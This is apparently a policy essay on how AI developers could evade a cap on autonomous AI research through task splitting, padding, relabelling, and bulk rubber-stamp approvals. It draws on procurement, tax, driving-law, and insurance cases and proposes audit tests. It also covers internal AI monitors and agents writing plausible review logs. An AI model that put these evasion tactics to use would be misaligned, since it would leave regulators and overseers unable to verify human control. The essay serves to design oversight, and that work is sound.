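British courts have a more exact test for what they call salami-slicing. According to Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one*, the courts treat projects as one if the projects are really "integral parts of an inevitably more substantial development". But in a dispute over a relief road and a nearby housing development, described by Hawkins in *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, the Court of Appeal held that a combined effect on the environment does not by itself make two sets of works a single project.

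The test gives sensible answers when applied to research. Planning an experiment and reading its results should count as one task, since neither is useful alone. Two experiments that both improve the next model remain two tasks, even though their effects add up. But someone who understands the work has to make each judgment, so an auditor could apply the test only to a sample.

A good legal test also does little without enforcement. Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that Ireland changed its legislation after the 1999 ruling and has more recently halted peat-cutting by the state-owned company and some commercial operators. Yet in June 2026 the European Commission referred Ireland to the court again, because significant cutting continued without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. These sites are numerous, though not necessarily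 fragments of larger ones, and local authorities were not acting against them. A regulator would face the same difficulty with thousands of minor research tasks.

### Cheap output and the "90% of code" dispute

A share can also mislead when some of what a firm counts has little value. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered what it would mean for AI to write 90% of the code at Anthropic. On a simple reading, total output would be ten times as large, because engineers writing as much as before would produce only a tenth of it. The post instead guessed that productivity would less than double, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code".

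A reader objected in the comments that the 90% referred to code engineers had committed to the company's relevant repositories. Since engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they submit, the reader said, a gain of less than four times would be surprising.

Both figures are compatible with AI writing 90% of the lines, so we can't tell from that share which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines by hand, each worth one unit of value, and AI adds 900 lines. If an AI-written line is worth a ninth of a unit on average, the total is 200 units, so productivity has doubled and AI's share of the value is 50%. If an AI-written line is worth a third of a unit, the total is 400 units, so productivity has quadrupled and AI's share is 75%. In practice, engineers who use AI probably write less by hand, which would make the gains smaller.

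Low-value AI output makes a developer look more automated than it is, so a developer under a cap would benefit from adding low-value human output instead. AI could reduce the staff time this takes. An agent could generate 600 small questions a month, such as which of two colours a graph should use, and staff could answer each in a minute. Each answer would count as an assisted task, and the padding would take ten hours a month instead of 50.

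To counter padding, a cap could set a minimum task size and ignore any task that would take a skilled person less than an hour without AI. That would exclude trivial questions, but also decisive ideas that take ten minutes. The firm could also bundle sixty trivial questions into one "interface review" that passes the minimum, so auditors would still have to open some of the larger records to see what they contain.

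### Traces in the task records

The best evidence of manipulation often comes from comparing records from before and after a rule takes effect. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, made this comparison for a Czech reform of July 2006, which let public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid on contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the new thresholds.

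An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covered more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. Palguta and Pertold fitted a smooth curve to the number of contracts at each value, leaving out the stretch just below the threshold, and used the curve to estimate how many contracts that stretch would normally contain. For construction, the excess over that estimate was more than nine times the number expected in an ordinary band of 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500). The corresponding figures were about three times for services and two for goods.

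They found no significant excess of contracts just below the threshold in 2005. The excess appeared in the year of the reform for goods and services and a year later for construction, and it stayed at the threshold even as inflation raised the price of similar projects. Estimates based on the pre-reform distribution were smaller but still large. By a rough calculation, manipulation affected 11% of the contracts that used the new simplified procedure. The rule also served its purpose less well, since companies with untraceable owners were about three times as likely to win the contracts just below the threshold.

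A cap on a monthly share sets no threshold for individual tasks, so an auditor would not expect them to cluster at one size unless the rule also contained a time limit or a minimum. Comparing task counts over time is still useful. If the example firm goes from 1,000 to 1,600 tasks in the month the cap takes effect, with the same staff and computers, it should have to explain the increase. The regulator would need about a year of task records from before the cap was proposed, because a firm that expected it could change its habits early.

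The total can also stay at 1,000, as in the bottom row of the table, in which case the auditor would have to check task size separately for assisted and autonomous work. In that row, the average assisted task shrinks by a fifth and the average autonomous task grows by 60%. Measures such as computing time, changed lines of code or elapsed hours would all show some of this change. If a firm has adopted smaller tasks everywhere, both averages should fall together and the reported share should barely move.

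Chains of dependent tasks are more direct evidence of splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, searched Colombian contracts from 2018 to 2024 for purchases that officials had divided. They flagged contracts from the same buyer that were close together in date and similar in type, value and duration. An auditor could search for assisted tasks that one person opened on the same day for the same project, where each task used only the output of the one before. Research often proceeds in steps, so this test will flag honest work too, and the auditor should measure how much more common such chains became after the rule took effect.

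Manipulation isn't always harmful, and not everyone does it. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found that it did almost no damage to procurement outcomes and that the government paid less for the manipulated contracts. However, officials there had to hold some form of auction on either side of the threshold, so they had less room for favouritism. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. Some developers may also make tasks smaller so that people can understand and change them, which a cap is supposed to encourage.

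### Weighting tasks by hours

A cap could remove most of the incentive to split tasks by weighting each task by the hours a skilled person would need to do it without AI. Suppose each of the example firm's tasks would take eight hours. Its autonomous work would account for 3,200 of 8,000 hours, or 40%. Splitting each of the 600 assisted tasks in half produces 1,200 four-hour tasks, which still total 4,800 hours, so the share stays at 40%. Merging tasks doesn't change the share either. Adding 600 five-minute tasks lowers it only to 39.8%.

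To reach 25% by padding, the firm would have to add 4,800 hours of human or assisted work, weighted by how long the work would take without AI. If AI makes staff ten times as fast at some undemanding kind of work, they can produce 4,800 hours of credit in 480 hours, which is less than the 600 hours that honest reviews would take.

Changing the estimates would be easier. If the firm halves its estimates for autonomous tasks, it reports 1,600 hours out of 6,400, or 25%. It gets the same result by lowering those estimates by a third and raising the estimates for assisted tasks by a third. The required factor is 2, as it was for splitting, but it comes from biased judgment instead of a visible change in the number of records. Czech and Colombian officials also estimated the values of their own contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz found that at the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, officials mostly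 reduced the estimate instead of dividing the purchase. In their model, officials do this more when each separate purchase takes more effort, so a cap that makes splitting harder should increase the pressure on the estimates.

The regulator could require the firm to record each estimate before work starts, or publish standard hours for common types of task. Fixed standards are hard to manipulate, but they become outdated, and staff could choose whichever category has the more convenient number. A stronger check is to have outside experts re-estimate a sample of tasks without knowing which ones agents did autonomously. A general tendency to guess low affects both kinds of task and cancels out of the share, so the experts need to look only for a difference between autonomous tasks and the rest.

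Suppose honest estimates of how long the same task would take by hand typically differ by a factor of two. Over 50 autonomous and 50 assisted tasks, chance would typically shift the ratio between the two kinds by only about 15%, so a twofold bias would stand out. At half an hour per task, the check would take 50 hours of expert time and require access to confidential research. It would not catch a firm with a true share of 27%, which could report 25% with a bias of only 11%. It would also work poorly for tasks that no person would attempt without AI, such as comparing ten thousand versions of an experiment, because nobody can realistically estimate how long those would take by hand.

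## Checking the label: autonomous work reported as assisted

Rules about what counts as one task do nothing to stop a developer from putting the wrong label on it. Relabelling means recording an autonomous task as assisted. The example firm needs to relabel only 150 of its 400 autonomous tasks:

reported share = (400 − 150) / 1,000 = 250 / 1,000 = 25%

Honest reviews of the same 150 tasks would take about 600 hours a month, whereas relabelling a task only requires editing one database field. Relabelling also leaves fewer traces than splitting or padding, because the number of tasks and the hours spent on them stay the same.

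To meet a cap of c, a firm whose true share is s must relabel a fraction 1 − c/s of its autonomous tasks. That fraction is 37.5% for the example firm, 72% for a firm with a true share of 90%, and only about 7% for a firm at 27%.

Weighting tasks by hours can make relabelling easier. Under such a rule, the example firm would have to relabel 1,200 of its 3,200 autonomous hours. It could do this by changing only thirty labels if thirty of its autonomous tasks would each take a person 40 hours. An auditor should therefore start with the largest tasks labelled as assisted.

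### Where the label can bend

A firm might report autonomous work as assisted by citing human involvement that the cap's definition does not count, such as writing the instruction. The table shows what the example firm would report under four looser readings of the definition, using an assumed breakdown of its 400 autonomous tasks.

| A task counts as assisted if a person... | Autonomous tasks this relabels | Reported share |
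|---|---|---|
| wrote the agent's instruction | 240 | 16% |
| chose the overall goal | 340 | 6% |
| could have stopped the agent | 400 | 0% |
| edited the output afterwards | 160 | 24% |

Any one of these readings brings the firm under the cap, and the firm need not state a single false fact about a task.

It is hard to establish who wrote an instruction because agents can instruct other agents. Suppose a researcher asks a lead agent to improve the filtering of training data, and the lead agent divides the work into 50 jobs for other agents. She wrote one instruction, but the firm could record all 50 jobs as human-instructed because each traces back to her request. She might also paste in an instruction that an agent drafted, and the log would list her as its author.

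A rule that counted research as assisted because a person chose its goal would measure only whether AI systems set the company's agenda. Practically all AI research serves a goal that some person chose, and a goal such as "make the model better at chemistry" can cover months of work. A firm could still argue with some justification that choosing the goal should count, because it can be the most valuable contribution to a project.

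The loosest test is whether a person could have intervened. Mint reports that every action by the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure and does not claim that it counts as human participation in the research. But under a loosely worded cap, a developer with similar systems could truthfully describe all its agents' work as monitored even if people looked at only about 50 transcripts a week.

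A rule could instead require the person to have intervened, but then a task would not count as assisted if a careful reviewer found nothing wrong. Firms would have a reason to ask reviewers to change something in every task, whether or not it needed changing.

Light editing is easier to deal with. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code and an engineer renames a variable, the log shows a human change. An auditor can run the code from before and after the edit, and if both versions behave identically, the edit was cosmetic. For a written result, the auditor can check whether the edit changed a number, a conclusion or a recommendation.

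A firm could also label tasks by the type of session, which its software records automatically. Anthropic distinguishes agents that run autonomously from interactive agents, which an employee directs. But Business Today reports that by August the interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, so an hour of interactive agent work involved, on average, at most ten minutes of an employee's time. Employees surely made real decisions in some of that work and probably did not in some of it, but the session type does not show which.

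### The same work at 0%, 26% or over 90%

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how much depends on the automation level at which a rule starts to count.

| The rule counts work from | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D | Against a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 (autonomous) | 0% | Far below |
| AL4 (AI leads) | 26% | Just above |
| AL3 (AI collaborates) | More than 90% | Far above |

All three rows describe the same work, so the spread shows how much the share depends on the definition. It is not evidence of manipulation, because Anthropic disclosed all three figures together and was not subject to a cap.

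The cap's definition of autonomous work falls between AL4 and AL5. If Anthropic's ratings are right, its share under that definition could be anywhere from 0% to 26%, depending on how often the people who supervised AL4 work had a real chance to change the result, which the published figures do not include.

A rule that counted tasks rated AL4 or higher would depend heavily on how graders separate AL4 from AL3. The two levels differ only in how closely a person directs the agent, so a few extra sentences in a prompt could change the rating. A developer at 26% could report 25% by moving just one in 26 of its AL4 tasks down a level, and honest graders could easily differ by more than that.

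Rating whole categories of work can also hide autonomous tasks. Raj notes that no measured area of Anthropic's R&D was fully autonomous. Individual tasks within those areas may still have run without a person. Suppose the example firm sorts its 1,000 tasks into 20 categories of 50, and agents do 20 tasks in each category autonomously. If it gives each category the label that fits most of its tasks, it reports an autonomous share of 0%, although the true share is still 40%. A cap therefore needs a label for each task, even if category ratings are good enough for following a trend.

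### Cars with a person at the wheel

California has already had a dispute over whether a machine still counts as autonomous when a person is watching it. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars, with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. Autonomous vehicles needed a testing permit, and Uber did not have one. According to Fortune (2016), state law defined autonomous vehicles by their "capability" to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person".

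Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving programme, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars still needed an operator to monitor them at all times and so fell outside the definition. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit, and complained that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had not explained the difference. He denied that Uber was looking for a loophole.

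The DMV rejected the argument. Its chief counsel told Uber in a letter of 14 December that operating the cars without a permit was illegal, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the state's attorney general, threatened court action and noted that 20 other companies had obtained permits. The DMV then revoked the registration of 16 cars and Uber withdrew them from the city, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reports. No court had by then decided whose reading of the definition was right.

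Uber's comparison with Tesla had some merit, since both companies relied on a person to watch the software. But 20 other companies had accepted the label that Uber refused, which made Uber's interpretation look unusual. A regulator with reports from several AI developers could likewise compare how they label the same kind of task.

California's definition depends on what the car can do, so the DMV did not have to check whether Uber's operators were paying attention. That is convenient for issuing permits, but a similar definition would work badly in a cap. It would count a task as autonomous whenever the agent could have finished it alone, even if a researcher had worked on it closely, so involving people would not help a firm meet the cap. The cap has to depend on what people did, which is much harder to verify.

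In a December 2020 letter to the same regulator, quoted by Carscoops, a Tesla lawyer wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, the name under which Tesla sold the software. The letter placed both products at Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. CarBuzz explains that a Level 2 system handles steering, speed or both, while the driver does everything else and stays ready to take over. Tesla also told the DMV that it did not expect the final release to make the software responsible for the whole driving task, according to The Deep Dive.

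Tesla told the public something different. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) describes a DMV memo about the gap between the chief executive's claims and the engineering. In California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the regulator ruled that Tesla's marketing was misleading. The advertisements had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV held that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still cannot. This matches what Tesla had told it in 2020, so the false label was in the advertisements.

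An auditor of a cap should therefore compare what a developer tells the regulator with what it tells customers, investors and job applicants. A firm that reports mostly assisted research but advertises that its agents run the laboratory should explain the discrepancy, although the advertisement may be the exaggeration. This check can take years to produce results. In the Tesla case, the advertising began in May 2021, and the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023 and issued its decision in December 2025.

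The Level 2 label also depends partly on what the manufacturer expects of the driver. A developer could similarly write a policy that makes a named researcher responsible for supervising every agent and then label all the work as assisted. An auditor would still need evidence that the supervision took place, because the policy would only show who was responsible for it.

### When firms classify themselves

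The best measured evidence of relabelling comes from Chinese tax policy. China gives substantial tax cuts to firms whose spending on research and development, as a share of sales, exceeds a threshold that depends on the firm's size. Using administrative tax data, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that firms responded by reporting significantly more research spending, partly because they relabelled other expenses as research. Some of the relabelled money came from administrative expenses, according to a 2017 summary by Chen and colleagues.

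They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research spending. This is a structural estimate, made by fitting a model of firms' choices to the data, so unlike a count of false invoices, it depends on the model's assumptions. For comparison, the example firm would report 750 assisted tasks, of which 150 (20%) are falsely labelled. The Chinese firms wanted to get above a minimum, while the AI developer wants to stay below a maximum, but both move items between categories without changing the total.

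Part of the Chinese response was real. The same model implies that doubling a firm's real research spending raises its productivity by 9%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that modest benefits to other firms are enough to justify the programme. Their simulations also suggest that where relabelling is common, a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit. The programme was a subsidy, so this result may not carry over to a cap, but it is some evidence that a threshold can still be useful when firms relabel.

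A New York City law shows what can happen when firms decide whether a rule applies to them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the audit report and post a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

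The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, because employers had substantial discretion to decide whether their tools were covered. A missing report could mean that an employer used no such tool, had decided its tool was outside the law, or was ignoring the law, and an outsider could not tell which. Wright and colleagues draw a lesson for policymakers about how much discretion to give regulated parties. *Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that auditors, vendors and employers ended up deciding for themselves what the law meant in practice.

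A developer that files a report under a cap is at least visible, but it can still leave autonomous work out of the report. If it has to list only its autonomous tasks, it can remove one by relabelling it as assisted. Requiring it to list every assisted task as well, with the reason for the label, gives an auditor something to check.

### The developer as its own judge

The developer knows the work best and so is well placed to label it, but it also gains from every task labeled assisted instead of autonomous. Neither its staff nor its models can be relied on to label the work impartially, even if nobody intends to mislead.

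Researchers may sincerely overestimate their part in their own work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into their answers. Under a cap, an employee who says she made the decisions also helps her employer and defends the importance of her job.

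An AI judge can grade thousands of tasks, but its grades may be far off. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test on 240 paid freelance projects, in which human evaluators decided whether an agent's work was at least as good as a professional's. When the team tried AI judges instead, the judges scored one model almost three times too high and another about two and a half times too high, though they ranked the models correctly.

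Correct rankings are enough to show whether automation is rising, but a cap depends on the share itself. A 2.5-fold overestimate would turn a true share of 10% into a reported 25%. Judging who made the decisions in an experiment is a different task from judging the quality of a floor plan, so the error could differ in size or direction when measuring compliance with a cap. A developer would have much more reason to investigate errors that raised its reported share than errors that lowered it.

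Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today. A partial remedy is to compare a model's labels with automatically recorded data. Anthropic did this in a study of coding sessions, where a model classified each transcript and the researchers checked the classifications against records such as whether the session had added any lines of code. Such records can reveal that nobody typed anything during a task labelled "human wrote the fix", but not whether someone who typed "go ahead" had thought about it. A regulator could also require the developer to commit to a labelling model and its instructions before the reporting period starts, so that the developer can't try several versions and keep the most convenient one.

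Outside evaluators have less at stake but depend on the developer for information. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that AI assistance matters more than fully autonomous contributions at Anthropic. The statement begins "We were told". METR also saw internal documents on autonomous contributions and conducted about 15 interviews, but its published account is not an independent count of autonomous tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An auditor under a cap would need a legal right to the logs.

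### Tests for an auditor

The easiest test is to ask what a person decided. For every task it reports as assisted, the firm would have to log who made the decision, what they decided, when, and at least one alternative they could have chosen. The entry should also describe how the decision changed the result or, if the person accepted the result unchanged, what they checked and what would have made them refuse. At two minutes per task, the example firm would spend 25 hours a month logging 750 tasks. An agent could write plausible entries in seconds, so the auditor should interview some of the people named, without warning, and compare their accounts with the log.

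Replaying the log tests whether the human input mattered. The auditor restarts the agent from just before the input and runs it several times with the input and several times without it. Several runs are needed because agents often behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose the agent recommends the same training recipe in nine of ten runs with the researcher's comment. The comment probably made little difference if the agent also recommends that recipe in nine of ten runs without it, but mattered a great deal if the agent does so in only two.

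Twenty replays of a long training run would cost far too much, so this test suits short experiments and tasks where the agent can stop at a recommendation. The firm must also keep the version of the model that did the original work. A replay cannot measure the contribution of a reviewer who checked a sound result and rightly left it alone, so it should never be the only ground for rejecting a label.

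Blind rating is a broader check. Outside experts receive the logs of a sample of tasks without the firm's labels and apply the cap's definition themselves. If the example firm has relabelled 150 tasks, the experts should rate about one in five of its reported assisted tasks as autonomous. The sample should also include tasks reported as autonomous, because ordinary mistakes go in both directions. If the experts change many labels from assisted to autonomous and hardly any the other way, the firm's labels are biased, though the bias could come from wishful thinking rather than intent.

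If the reported share falls suddenly, the auditor can relabel a sample of earlier tasks using the firm's current method. Suppose the example firm reported 40% before the cap and 25% in the first month under it. If the earlier tasks now also come out near 25%, the labelling method has changed and the work is probably the same. The firm can defeat this test by using the new method from its first report.

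### Where honest raters would still disagree

Some tasks would divide raters who had complete logs and nothing to gain.

| Task | Reason to call it assisted | Reason to call it autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher writes a twelve-page plan; an agent carries it out and an automatic test accepts the result | Her choices fixed most of the outcome | Nobody decided anything after the instruction |
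| An agent narrows fifty options to three and a researcher picks one | The choice changed the result | The agent had already made most of the selection |
| A researcher corrects one setting on the first day of a three-week run | The correction affected everything after it | The agent made hundreds of later choices alone |
| An expert reads a very intricate analysis for a day and accepts it | She had the time and authority to refuse | She may not have understood it well enough to find an error |

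The definition classifies the first case as autonomous because it covers only work from the instruction onward, but many researchers would find that perverse. This classification would also give the firm a reason to have her write a one-page plan and make the remaining choices during the run. The other three cases depend on how much influence or understanding is enough, and no wording will entirely remove the need for judgment. A regulator could publish its rulings on real examples so that firms and raters at least resolve similar cases the same way.

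Disagreement among raters matters less when a firm is far from the cap. Suppose raters agree that 340 of the example firm's 1,000 tasks are autonomous and 560 are assisted, but disagree about the other 100. The autonomous share is then between 34% and 44%, and the firm is over the cap whichever label the disputed tasks get. With 220 clearly autonomous tasks and 100 disputed ones, the range would be 22% to 32%, and the firm's compliance would depend on the disputed labels.

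## Checking the approvals: batch sign-off without real review

A cap can block simple relabelling by requiring a named person to approve every assisted task. The developer can still comply on paper by having staff sign for work they have not examined. This is called nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, because the signer lacks the time, information or power to change the result. With 150 such signatures a month from real employees, the example firm can report a share of 25% while its true share stays at 40%.

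### What makes an approval real

The 2024 red line did not specify what human approval involves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* partly fills that gap by recommending that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. These recommendations apply to a company as a whole, but a cap needs a standard for each individual approval.

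An approval is real only if the reviewer has enough time to examine the result, the information to judge it, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the power to refuse without penalty. A reviewer who has time but sees only the agent's summary lacks information, because the agent chose what the summary includes. An expert on data pipelines may lack the competence to judge a new training method. A researcher who understands the work lacks the power to refuse if her manager will pass the task to someone else when she does.

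Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They point out that at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, a person approves the output but need not understand it. Reviewers can also become less competent. The paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. A firm could therefore appoint qualified reviewers who, a few years later, can no longer judge the work.

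European data-protection law has a similar test in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators finalised in 2018 say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, such as by having an employee confirm whatever the computer decides. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, so a regulator has to infer from the circumstances whether the person could have considered the data.

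The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since companies could otherwise get around the law by dividing the process between them.

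By this reasoning, an agent's recommendation would count as the decision under a cap whenever reviewers nearly always follow it. This rule would catch many approvals given without real review, but it would also penalise careful reviewers who rarely reject anything because the agent is very good. A high rate of agreement is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that reviewers didn't really check the work.

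### Reading 60,000 lines in five hours

Suppose each of the example firm's 150 extra tasks changes 400 lines of code, or 60,000 lines in total. The table shows how fast reviewers would have to read, depending on how long they spend on each task.

| Time per task | Total time for 150 tasks | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 600 hours | 100 |
| 90 minutes | 225 hours | 267 |
| 20 minutes | 50 hours | 1,200 |
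| 2 minutes | 5 hours | 12,000 |

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied how reading speed affects the number of mistakes reviewers find. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had followed a method that includes reviewing their own work. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, with developers catching more than half of the defects in their code. At 200 lines an hour, the firm's 60,000 lines would take 300 hours, so even the 90-minute reviews are slightly rushed.

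An article on CMCrossroads, a website for software developers, uses data from a vendor of code-review tools to set a higher limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. The two-minute approvals work out to 12 times that rate.

Neither figure would make a good legal minimum. Developers in the 2009 study reviewed code they had written themselves, and reading an agent's code may well take longer. But a reviewer of research does not always need to read every line. If an agent has compared two orders of training data, the reviewer mainly needs to check whether the comparison was fair and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. An expert might do this in half an hour without reading most of the code, but is unlikely to in two minutes.

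### Claims and foreclosures signed in bulk

Doctors working for a US health insurer have approved decisions at this speed. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through one system, including 121,000 rejected by a single doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

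At Cigna, an algorithm flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 rejections. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was incorrect that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It added that these reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A former executive said that colleagues had worried about whether the system was legal and that the company's lawyers had approved it.

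Cigna's doctors had medical qualifications and formal authority over the claims. If the former employees are right, the doctors lacked time and information, so a rule that checked only a reviewer's job title and authority would have accepted every signature. A proper review could cost more than paying a claim of a few hundred dollars, and signing in bulk removed that cost. A developer under a cap could similarly use bulk signatures to keep autonomous tasks that it would otherwise have to drop or review properly.

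Cigna's patients could appeal a rejection, which gave some decisions a second review, but no one outside an AI developer is in a position to appeal a careless approval of an experiment. A later ProPublica article reported a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance system for older people. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These were different decisions from the 1.2-second rejections, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 80% is not the error rate of the bulk system.

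US mortgage companies submitted documents in court that employees had signed in bulk. A GMAC Mortgage employee testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute. Many were affidavits stating that he had personal knowledge of facts he had not checked. The banks generally maintained that the errors were procedural and that the borrowers had defaulted. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over these and other abuses.

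An affidavit is a stronger safeguard than a click on "approve", because a false one can be a crime, yet people still signed affidavits without reading the files. If a cap required reviewers to swear that they had examined each task, false approvals would be easier to punish but probably not rare. The GMAC case came to light because lawyers asked the man who signed what he had done. An auditor should have the same right to question reviewers.

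In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when nobody breaks them. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Yet human oversight reassures the public and gives officials a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise face more opposition. It also shifts blame for failures to the employees who were supposed to catch them.

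A cap could have the same effect. A government that learned that AI did 40% of a developer's research autonomously might investigate if there were no cap, but if 150 worthless signatures brought the reported share down to 25%, it would see a firm complying with the cap. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Similarly, a regulator enforcing a cap could count approvals only from firms that had shown that their reviewers catch mistakes. This would be expensive for small developers, and the regulator would have to retest firms because their reviews could get worse after they passed.

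### How honest firms drift into nominal approval

A firm can end up with nominal approvals even if nobody intends to game anything, because agents produce more work each month and reviewers do not read any faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

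He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, apparently through real work. For example, the typical pull request grew larger, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. But the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

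The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

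Suppose a cap had applied to this company at the end of the study. If any human review had been enough to count a pull request as assisted rather than autonomous, 68% would have qualified. If the rule had required a written comment, only 21% would have. The gap of 47 percentage points shows how much a reported share could depend on approvals without a written comment. Neither figure is the true share of human participation, because developers had directed much of the AI's work before the review, and a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

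The company's code did not obviously get worse. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. After the mandate, reviewers still checked AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. He and colleagues caution that their quality measures are coarse and would miss problems that build slowly. Stable quality is also only partly reassuring for a cap, because code can work well without anyone understanding it.

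Evidence from open-source projects, whose records are public, is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues studied more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Yet about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use still had a human reviewer, about the same as before. A regulator that only counted reviews of those pull requests would have missed the decline in comments.

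*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by humans working with AI got no explicit review before they were closed, and that contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster and lighter scrutiny than core members. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. People may therefore review AI's work quite thoroughly when they do review it, but there is a risk that they review a shrinking share of it.

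AI reviewers do not clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that using AI for reviews eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with them. Its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded. An AI review also cannot make a task count as assisted under the cap, because the definition requires a human decision.

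AI developers face the same pressure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark does not establish how the whole company works, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little code he reads.

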